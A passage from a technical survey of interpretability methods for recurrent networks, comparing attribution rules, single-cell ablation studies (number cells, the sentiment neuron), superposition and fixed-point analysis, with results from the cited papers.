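Removing "not" from the input changes the score from −0.42 to +0.54, which supports the rules that give "not" a negative score. The other three show at which word the state changed, which is useful but doesn't establish which word was responsible.

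The rules differ in another way when "not" acts through a gate. Suppose another cell stores "not" and lowers this cell's input gate at "good" from 0.9 to 0.1, while the candidate stays at 0.8. The cell gains 0.08 instead of 0.72. Relevance propagation credits "good" with the 0.08 and gives "not" nothing for the 0.64 it blocked. Contextual decomposition is more informative here because it assigns 0.72 to "good" alone, nothing to "not" alone and 0.08 to the whole phrase, which shows an interaction of −0.64.

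The same issue arises in Mamba. If we treat its input-dependent coefficients as gates and assign them no relevance, each position's share of the output is its entry in the implicit attention map times its input. The rule therefore has the same limitation as the map.

### Tests with known answers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared several attribution rules on tasks simple enough for the correct attribution to be clear. A one-cell LSTM read a sequence of numbers, two of which were marked by their position in the input vector, and learned either to add the marked numbers or to subtract the second from the first. They trained 50 networks per task. A good attribution should give all the relevance to the two marked numbers, in proportion to their values.

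They also included two general methods. Gradient × input multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input. Occlusion replaces an input with zeros and measures the change in the score.

On addition, both of these worked almost perfectly, as did contextual decomposition and relevance propagation that assigns no relevance to the gates. Subtraction was harder because the network has to remember which number came first. The table shows the correlation between each number and its relevance, which should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

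| Method | First number | Second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, nothing for gates | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |
| Relevance propagation, half for gates | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |

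Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the network's training data had no sequences with only one marked number. They suspect that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were saturated, and a sum of separate contributions describes saturated gates poorly. They regard the task as a minimum requirement, so passing it does not show that a method works on a large network that processes text.

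They then used a BiLSTM that rates film reviews on a five-point scale. They deleted up to three words from sentences it had classified correctly, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much accuracy fell. The results were scaled so that random deletion scored 0 and deletion guided by occlusion scored 100. Relevance propagation that assigns no relevance to the gates scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient × input 66 and the proportional rule 15. The test favors occlusion, which chooses words by nearly the same operation.

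The same network showed the pattern from the worked example. Across 213 two-word phrases in which a negation turned a positive word negative, the negation received an average relevance of 2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word received −1.4. In their earlier study, Arras and colleagues found that the sign of the relevance given to "not" depended on what followed. When they explained the "very negative" class, "not" counted for it before "funny" and against it before "horrible".

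### Tests on ordinary text

Deleting words leaves broken sentences, so the prediction may change because of the damage rather than the missing information. Du and colleagues avoided part of this problem by deleting whole clauses from 142 film reviews, each with two clauses joined by "but". Removing the clause that REAT scored higher lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.318 for an LSTM and 0.311 for a GRU. The best competing methods lowered it by 0.253 and 0.301, so REAT's advantage was clear for the LSTM but very small for the GRU.

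An attribution can also suggest a direct test. In one example, an LSTM classified a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT attributed more of that prediction to "terribly" than to any other word. Replacing "terribly" with "extremely" or "very" made the prediction strongly positive. In two other reviews, changing "extremely" to "terribly" turned a positive prediction negative.

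Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, designed two tests that keep sentences intact. In the first, they shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each group. An explanation method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a document of the predicted class. In the second, a network read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb was singular or plural. A method scored a hit if it ranked the subject highest.

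The table shows the percentage of hits for mixtures of newsgroup posts and for correctly predicted verbs. Poerner and colleagues introduced LIMSSE, which runs the network on many short pieces of the text and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

| Method | Posts, GRU | Posts, LSTM | Verbs, GRU | Verbs, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| Surviving parts of the memory | 75 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
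| LIMSSE | 85 | 83 | 62 | 67 |
| Gradient × input | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Occlusion of one word | 78 | 60 | 91 | 86 |
| Length of the gradient | 45 | 25 | 48 | 63 |
| Random word | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |
| Word just before the verb | – | – | 66 | 66 |

Relevance propagation was the most consistent method. LIMSSE did best on the mixed posts. On verbs, it did no better than always choosing the last word, because its pieces have at most six words and often miss the subject. The length of the gradient has no sign, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Poerner and colleagues advise against the memory method of Murdoch and Szlam despite its good results on LSTMs, because it follows only the additive path through the memory. The same limitation caused "good" to be blamed in the worked example.

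Both tests assume that the network uses the evidence a person would expect. A network might predict a plural verb from "few" instead of the noun, and a faithful method would then lose a point. Poerner and colleagues accept this and treat the results as comparisons between methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

Hao reversed the verb test, using relevance propagation to check whether an LSTM language model identifies the subject. Across ten sentence types, the model predicted verbs more accurately in those where the subject more often received the most relevance (correlation 0.65). Hao concludes that the model matches verbs with their subjects.

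In the simplest sentences, however, such as "The senators laugh", the only words before the verb are "The" and the subject. The model always chose the right verb form, but the subject received the most relevance in only 65% of cases. In the rest, most of the relevance went to "The", which carries no information about number. Either the model uses "The" in some indirect way or the rule for assigning relevance misdirects it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

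### Why gradient scores fade for early inputs

Gradient scores have another weakness on long sequences. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, measured how strongly the memory of an LSTM language model responds to a change in an earlier word. The response fell sharply over about five words, although some trace remained after more than 20. They averaged the gradients over the whole text before measuring their size, so effects with opposite signs in different contexts could cancel out.

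A fading gradient is a problem for explanation if the network still relies on the early input. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested this with artificial series of 100 steps and 100 features. Each series was random noise except for a block of features, which the researchers shifted up in one class and down in the other. They checked whether the gradient highlighted the block.

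When the block covered steps 30 to 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, so it must have used the block. Yet on a scale from 0 to 1, its gradient map overlapped the block by 0.000, and by only 0.019 when the block was in the last 30 steps. The case with the block in the first 30 steps is less informative because the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time, so there was little to explain.

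Ismail and colleagues derive the fading from the update rule. If the terms that pass through the recurrent weights die out, they argue, each step back multiplies the gradient by

$$o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_t) \odot f_t$$

This overstates the effect. Only the forget gates multiply the gradient at every step along the memory, while the output gate and the slope of tanh apply once, when the network reads the memory out. A forget gate of 0.98 would preserve 55% of the gradient over 30 steps. The fading in their experiments therefore depends on the gates those networks learned and is not the same in every LSTM.

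Their remedy is to change the network. With input-cell attention, the LSTM no longer reads only the current input $x_t$. It reads several weighted averages of all inputs so far:

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\left(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\right) \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Here $X_t$ contains the inputs up to step $t$, and each row of $A_t$ holds one set of weights that add up to 1. The matrix $M_t$ replaces $x_t$ in the gates. Every input now has a short path to the last step, so its gradient does not have to pass through the whole memory. For the middle block, the overlap rose from 0.000 to 0.124, which is still low. The map also describes the new network, which may use its inputs differently from the old one.

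An experiment on brain scans gives some evidence that the original LSTM relied on earlier activity that its own gradient largely failed to show. The networks had to recognise which task a person was performing from a scan that ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, but more than 70% of the features that the LSTM's gradient ranked in the top tenth came from that period. Removing these features lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features that the modified network had ranked highest lowered it by 6%.

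Ismail and colleagues tested only the plain gradient, which they took to be representative of more complex methods. The plain gradient measures how much the score would change if an input changed, so a late input can rank high even if it contributed little. Gradient × input and relevance propagation recovered the early numbers in the subtraction task, but the test sequences in that task had only 13 or 14 steps.

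## Testing whether a cell matters

A cell can track quotations perfectly and still have almost no effect on the network's predictions, because its weights to the output layer and to other cells' gates may all be close to zero. A cell with larger outgoing weights may also be dispensable if other cells hold the same information.

The direct test is to change the cell and see whether the output changes. Attribution scores for words don't show whether a cell matters, because they divide a prediction among inputs, not cells.

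### Switching a cell off

The usual test is ablation. A researcher measures the network's accuracy on a task that depends on the property in question, then fixes one cell's activation at zero at every step and measures the accuracy again without retraining the network.

The effect of removing a cell means little without a comparison. If removing one cell lowers accuracy by two points, and removing any of several hundred others lowers it by about the same amount, that cell is not unusually important. The researcher therefore repeats the test for every other cell. To test a group of ten cells, the researcher compares the effect of removing it with the effect of removing many random groups of ten.

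### Two cells for grammatical number

In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", even though "cars" is closer to it. Linguists call an intervening noun like "cars" an attractor. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Yair Lakretz and colleagues looked for the cells that make this agreement possible. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 cells each and was trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

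They generated sentences from fixed templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The network was right if it gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then ablated each of the 1,300 cells in turn. Two cells in the second layer, 776 and 988, had by far the largest effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

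| Between subject and verb | Subject | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | either | 100 | – | – |
| One or two adverbs ("most probably") | either | 99.3–100 | – | – |
| "openly and deliberately" | singular | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| "openly and deliberately" | plural | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| A name ("near Pat") | singular | 99.3 | – | – |
| A name ("near Pat") | plural | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
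| Noun of the same number | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| Noun of the same number | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Noun of the other number | singular | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Noun of the other number | plural | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Noun of the same number and an adverb | singular | 99.5 | – | – |
| Noun of the same number and an adverb | plural | 99.8 | – | – |
| Noun of the other number and an adverb | singular | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
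| Noun of the other number and an adverb | plural | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Sentences from a corpus | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. With an attractor between the subject and verb, accuracy mostly fell to about chance. On the corpus sentences, removing 988 lowered accuracy by less than 10 points, so a test on ordinary text alone could have missed the unit's importance.

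The gates of both cells behave as expected for a memory of grammatical number. At the subject, the forget gate closes, which clears the old content, and the input gate opens if the subject has the number that the cell stores. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, so the attractor doesn't overwrite the stored number. The exception is the word right after the subject, where the input gate is still partly open. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

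Both cells store their number as a negative value, and the weights from 988 to singular verbs are negative too, so the product raises the scores of those verbs. Suppose 988 has a hidden value of −0.6, with a weight of −1.5 to "greets" and 0.5 to "greet". It then adds 0.9 to the score of "greets" and takes 0.3 from "greet". If the intact scores are 2.1 and 1.6, removing the cell changes them to 1.2 and 1.9, and the network picks the wrong verb. (These numbers are invented.)

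Agreement over short distances survived because other cells also store number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the rest of the network. The classifier was correct until the second noun, then gave the opposite answer, so these cells hold the number of the latest noun. Ten of them had output weights like those of 776 and 988. Removing the ten together harmed performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

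### A cell that may control the gates

To find what keeps the forget gates of cells 776 and 988 open until the verb, Lakretz and colleagues fitted a regression that used all the cells to predict how many grammatical phrases were open at each word. The regression explained 85% of the variance on new sentences and gave a small group of cells unusually large weights. Removing this group lowered accuracy on sentences with an attractor more than removing random groups of the same size did, although one of the five comparisons narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

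The value of one cell in the group, 1150, clearly rises between a subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb stands in between. Its weights to the forget gates of the number cells, 776 and 988, are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average of the other weights into those gates. Its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average. When 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0.

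The evidence that cell 1150 matters is weaker than the evidence for the number cells, 776 and 988. Its large weights show that it can act on the gates. But when Lakretz and colleagues removed each cell on its own, only removing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance. Other cells can presumably also keep the gates steady when 1150 is removed.

### Italian and French

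A finding from one network could be an accident of its training. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test on 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers ranked the cells by how much removing each one alone hurt performance, then removed the top ones together. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, removing fewer than four cells reduced every network's accuracy to chance, and two were enough on average. Removing more pushed accuracy below chance, which means the networks defaulted to the singular.

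In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important cell had the same gate pattern as in English. In seven of these, the cell used opposite signs for singular and plural, so it could store both. Gender was similarly concentrated in a few cells. Removing three cells reduced agreement between a noun and an adjective to close to chance when a noun of the other gender came between them.

If so few cells can store number over a distance, the network should fail when it has to store the number of two nouns at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number cells should already be storing the number of "boy", so they can't store that of "farmer", which the inner verb "watches" has to match. Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction in Italian, and the network did worse than chance on the inner verb. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb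 than on the outer one, but stayed above chance. This supports the ablation results, because a mechanism found with simple sentences predicted a failure on more complex ones.

The limit may not apply to every recurrent network. In a small network, *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021) used ablation to identify a single unit that encoded whether each of three successive nouns was singular or plural. This encoding failed when the nouns were further apart.

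In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) studied gender agreement in French, where an adjective or past participle has to match the gender of its noun. They trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia and tested agreement across as many as 11 words. The abstract reports one to five critical cells per network, but the table lists one to three. In some sentences with an attractor, removing one such cell lowered accuracy by over 40%. In the network they describe most fully, cell 870 mattered for the gender of plural nouns, cell 1098 for singular and plural nouns, and cell 958 for long or interrupted sentences.

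Removing gender cells harmed feminine agreement much more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default and needs no dedicated cell, much like the singular in Italian. They flag a cell when its effect is more than three standard deviations below average. If effects were normally distributed, about two of the 1,300 cells would pass this threshold by chance in each condition, so the large drops are more convincing than the number of flagged cells.

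### Following influence through the gates

Ablation identifies the cells that the network needs, but not the route by which the subject's number reaches the verb. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) traced this route in the same English LSTM, using the same kinds of sentence. They measured agreement by $q$, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. To isolate number, they averaged the word vectors of a noun's singular and plural forms, such as "boy" and "boys". They then moved in small steps from this neutral vector to the noun's actual vector and tracked the gradient of $q$.

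By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{(n_1 \to n_2)} \frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}$$

Here $x$ is the subject's word vector, and each step of a path leads from one gate or state, $n_1$, to the next, $n_2$. There are 16 paths when the verb directly follows the subject and 41,561 when a prepositional phrase and an adverb come between them.

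The same path had the most positive influence in every type of sentence. It runs through the candidate, memory and hidden state of the first layer, then into the memory of the second layer, where it stays until the verb. When the subject came directly before the verb, this path accounted for 47% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 33% for plural ones. In the longest sentences, it accounted for 7% and 3%. Even 3% is a lot, since an equal division among 41,561 paths would give each 0.002%.

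Most of the influence within this path ran through two cells, 776 and 988. Two quite different methods thus identify the same cells, but their results differ in two details. In the path analysis, both cells matter for singular and plural subjects alike, and they matter even when the verb comes right after the subject.

The second disagreement may arise because the gradient measures what flows through a cell in the intact network, while ablation measures what the network cannot replace. When the verb is next to the subject, cells that hold the latest noun's number can replace 776 and 988. Lu and colleagues also divided only the main path into cells, so they may have missed important cells on other paths.

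They then tested the path by calculating some gates and candidates normally and holding the rest at their average values. The table shows percentage accuracy for sentences with a prepositional phrase, averaged over singular and plural.

| Part calculated normally | Phrase only | Phrase and adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 96 |
| Only the subject's main path | 70 | 69 |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51 | 55 |
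| Everything except the other noun's main path | 93 | 99 |

Without the subject's path, the network does little better than guessing. Blocking the other noun's path improves accuracy, so attractors cause errors by using the same kind of path as the subject. Accuracies of 70% and 69% are far below those of the full network, so the subject's path is necessary but not sufficient to maintain performance, although Lu and colleagues describe it as sufficient.

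### What zero means to a cell

The other disagreement is about what value to give a cell when ablating it. Lu and colleagues point out that a value of zero need not mean the cell has no information about grammatical number. Cell 988 stores a strongly negative value for a singular subject and little for a plural one, so a value near zero indicates that the subject was not singular. Setting the cell to zero therefore changes little when the subject is plural, but makes a singular subject look plural. The label "singular unit" partly reflects this choice of zero.

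Setting a cell to zero can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The quote cell worked out by hand earlier stores either 1 or −1. A value of zero represents neither the inside nor the outside of a quotation, and other cells that depend on it receive an input that never occurred in training. The resulting errors may come from this abnormal state rather than the missing information. The effects spread because the altered hidden state enters the gates of every cell at the next step.

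Holding a unit at its average value can do more damage than setting it to zero, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found in an image classifier. The units in that network output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is a normal value for them. For the quote cell, the average over a text with equal amounts of speech and narration would itself be zero.

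A better replacement would be the cell's value recorded from another sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. The cell can take this value, and if it stores number, the network should become more likely to produce the other form of the verb.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known readable cell came from a network trained on Amazon reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million of these reviews. They then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a simple classifier to predict positive or negative sentiment from the final memory values.

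The classifier's penalty favoured giving weight to only a few units. Radford and colleagues inspected the weights and found that one unit stood out. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment.

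Radford and colleagues also tested whether the unit affected the network's output. They fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 at every step and let the network generate text. Samples generated at 1 included "Best hammock ever!", and samples generated at −1 included "A waste of time and money." The negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The unit clearly influences what the network writes, but the size of the effect is uncertain because they did not count how often the sentiment matched the fixed value.

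*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) examines the claim that the unit holds nearly all the information. Donnelly and Roegiest trained new classifiers on the same network's memory values, with and without the unit. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | SST (film) | MR (film) | CR (products) | IMDB (long film reviews) |
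|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron made almost no difference, so the other units contain enough information about sentiment to replace it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment neuron on SST. This disproves the claim that one unit holds all the information, but it also shows how unusual the sentiment neuron is, since it took about 100 other units to match it.

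The experiment removes the unit from the classifier's inputs and leaves the language model untouched, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the unit steers the generated text. The new classifiers could also learn to rely on other units. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes a stricter test on current language models. The test removes a sentiment direction, which is a combination of many units, and keeps a classifier trained on the unaltered model. Accuracy fell by 37.2 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions of matched size did not have this effect. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues had already found such directions in a range of models and shown by intervention that they affect the output (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023).

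The final memory value also depends heavily on how a review ends. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. A classifier that used the average of each unit over the whole text still reached 89.1%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word had little effect, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50.3%. These results fit Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment better than the idea that it represents the sentiment of the whole review.

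### Ranking cells without reading them

Ablating cells one at a time takes one run of the task per cell, and there are too many groups of cells to test them all. Two methods instead rank cells by a calculation that doesn't require their activations to follow a pattern people can interpret.

The first comes from engineering, where a standard way to study an unknown system is to feed it simple signals. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, took each cell out of a trained LSTM with its own input and recurrent weights, and treated it as a network of one cell. They then gave it two inputs:

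- **A step:** the input jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through. The size of the change in the output measures the cell's strength, and the time until the output settles near its final value measures its speed.
- **A sine wave:** the amplitude of the output is another measure of strength. Its frequency and its correlation with the input show whether the cell follows the wave, reverses it or changes its rhythm.

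In a 64-cell network that read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, the cells with short settling times did react first when the whole network ran. Hasani and colleagues then ablated every cell in 128-cell networks trained on four datasets. For handwritten digits and atmospheric carbon dioxide, removing cells with strong responses did more damage. For share prices, this pattern appeared mainly at the extremes of the ranking. For protein structure, removing any cell did about the same damage, whatever its rank.

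The method takes little compute, but it cuts the connections between cells. Cell 988 depends on other cells to open and close its gates at the right words, so we would learn little about grammar from its response to a step input in isolation. The method seems better suited to numerical series, where the speed and strength of a cell's response are meaningful in themselves.

The second method keeps the network whole and measures information. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, divide the units, which they call nodes, into a relay set $Y_R$ and the remaining nodes $Y_0$, and calculate

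$$I_R = H(X_{in};\,X_{out};\,Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

$I_R$ is the information that the inputs, the outputs and the relay set share but the remaining nodes do not contain. A network of 12 nodes has 4,096 possible relay sets. To avoid testing them all, the method starts with every node in the relay set and repeatedly removes the one whose removal reduces $I_R$ least, which takes only 77 calculations. The nodes that stay longest rank highest.

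Hintze and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 nodes each. In one task, the network had to store three bits and report them after a delay. In the other, it was shown a moving block and later had to report the block's size, direction and brightness. Setting the highest-ranked nodes for one property to zero harmed answers about that property more than answers about the others. Most properties were spread over several nodes, and many nodes carried information about more than one property.

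In GRUs and LSTMs, the information settled into particular nodes within about three steps and stayed there. In plain recurrent networks trained with a fixed delay, it kept moving from node to node, so a statement such as "node 5 stores the size" may be true at one step and false at the next. Training with varying delays made the plain networks keep the information in place too.

This measure can miss information that is duplicated across nodes. If two nodes hold identical copies of one bit, each alone has an $I_R$ of zero because the other still contains the bit, although the two together have an $I_R$ of one bit. Which copy ranks higher is arbitrary. Ablation has the same weakness, since removing one copy does not hurt performance. Hintze and colleagues tested only two simple tasks, and networks with thousands of units may contain many such copies.

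### Are selective units more important?

The search for readable cells assumes that a cell which responds to one thing is more important than a cell with a confusing pattern. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption in networks that classify images. They measured each unit's selectivity for a class of images as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

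Morcos and colleagues removed each unit and measured how much the network's overall loss rose. In a small network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Networks that had memorised randomly labelled images also depended more on single units than networks that had learned real patterns. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

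Part of the conflict with the number cells comes from the choice of score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Across units, selectivity predicted the largest loss in any one class well but the overall loss poorly.

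The number cells fit this pattern. Removing cell 988 lowered accuracy by less than 10 points on most types of sentence but brought it close to chance on a few. Removing it would probably barely change a score averaged over all next-word predictions, because few of them depend on a distant singular subject.

The two studies also selected their cells differently. Morcos and colleagues started with selective units and tested whether they were important, while Lakretz and colleagues found important cells by ablation and then looked at their activity. Some readable cells are important, but that doesn't imply that a cell found by colouring text is, so the quote and line-length cells of Karpathy and colleagues still need an ablation test. Morcos and colleagues studied only image networks. They caution that their results may not extend to units selective for features instead of whole classes, so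 the results may not apply to cells that track grammatical number.

Other cells can compensate for a removed one, which complicates both kinds of result. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that overlap between units can make ablating single units misleading. In the English LSTM, the cells for short-range agreement seemed irrelevant when removed one at a time but proved important when removed as a group. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. A cell may therefore still be in use even if removing it does no harm. A large loss is stronger evidence that a cell matters, provided that removing comparable cells does not cause a similar loss and the replacement value is normal for the cell.

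Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to develop such cells. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on class selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases selectivity made them worse. The number cells appeared in nearly all of the Italian networks, so ordinary training favours them. Testing whether agreement depends on number cells would require training an LSTM with a penalty on storing number in single cells and testing it on the same sentences.

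## Explanations that use the whole hidden state

Ablation revealed two cells that carry grammatical number across a sentence, but a network can also store a quantity along a direction in the hidden state, as a weighted sum of many cells. A readable cell is the special case in which that direction lies along a single coordinate.

### A sum that no single cell shows

Take an invented network with two cells, $a$ and $b$, and no gates. At each word it updates them by

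$$a_t = 0.6\,a_{t-1} + 0.39\,b_{t-1} + u_t \qquad b_t = 0.39\,a_{t-1} + 0.6\,b_{t-1} + v_t$$

The word "great" adds 1 to the first cell ($u = 1$), "delicious" adds 1 to the second ($v = 1$), and neutral words add nothing. The network predicts the sentiment from $a + b$.

| Word | First cell | Second cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| food | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| and | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
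| delicious | 0.49 | 1.48 | 1.97 |
| coffee | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.95 |

The first cell falls slightly at "delicious" and rises at "coffee", so someone who watched only that cell might conclude that it responds to drinks. The sum of the two cells rises by about 1 at each word of praise and otherwise hardly changes. Adding the two equations shows that each step multiplies the sum by 0.99, so its timescale is about 100 steps. Each cell directly keeps only 60% of its own value, which would give a timescale of two steps, but it also receives part of the other cell's value at each step.

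Ablating each cell separately would show that both matter, but not that the network stores the sum. Fixing the first cell at zero lowers the final sum from 1.95 to 0.60, and fixing the second lowers it to 0.13.

### More features than cells

A network can also store more features, or properties of its input, than it has cells, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small non-recurrent networks to compress five features into two coordinates and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

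Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with a value of 1 gives a reading of cos 72° = 0.31 along its neighbour's direction, instead of 0. The network can remove this interference by subtracting a small amount and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interference can add up when several features are present, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. Each of the two coordinates responds to at least four of the five features, so neither has a simple meaning.

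Having to remember past inputs makes the shortage of space in a recurrent network worse. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, trained networks to repeat their input after a fixed delay. The network has to store each input's age as well as its value to output it at the right time. If the update is linear, with recurrent matrix $W$, an input that enters along the direction $w$ lies along $W^s w$ after $s$ steps. A cell's value can therefore change because a stored input has grown older, even if the text contains nothing new that is relevant.

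With five features and a delay of one step, the network would need ten directions, one for each feature at each of two ages. The two-cell networks tended to keep a feature at every age or drop it altogether. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. Sharma and colleagues assumed that inputs were rare and independent, which may not hold for text, and their task required only repetition.

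### Finding the slow directions

The two-cell example was easy because its update was linear and its equations were known. For a trained network with hundreds of cells, researchers use a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak published in 2013. Let $F(h, x)$ be the network's whole update, which maps the old state $h$ and the current input $x$ to the new state.

1. **Collect states.** Run the network on ordinary text and record the hidden states it reaches.
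2. **Find fixed points.** Starting from these states, adjust $h$ to minimise $q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$, where $N$ is the number of cells. When $q$ is close to zero, the network stays where it is if it receives no input.
3. **Linearise.** Near a fixed point $h^*$, replace the update with a straight-line approximation, $\Delta h_t \approx J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,x_t$. Here $\Delta h$ is the distance from $h^*$, and the two matrices contain the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state and the input.
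4. **Read the slow directions.** Find the eigenvectors of $J_{rec}$, which are the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. If it multiplies one of them by $\lambda$ at each step, that direction has a timescale of $|1/\ln|\lambda||$.

In the two-cell example, the eigenvectors are the sum of the cells, with $\lambda = 0.99$, and their difference, with $\lambda = 0.21$. The timescale formula is the same as for a forget gate, but here the timescale includes the effect of feedback between the cells.

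### Sentiment as a position on a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They describe an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews in most detail:

- **States:** over 1,000 reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state. In an untrained LSTM, the variance was spread over many more.
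- **Fixed points:** the roughly 500 fixed points they found lay close to a single curve, which ran in the same direction as the weights that produce the prediction.
- **Timescales:** the slowest direction had a timescale of around 1,000 words and ran along the curve. The next two had timescales of around 100 words. The average review has about 175 words, so most other directions forget the beginning before the end arrives.
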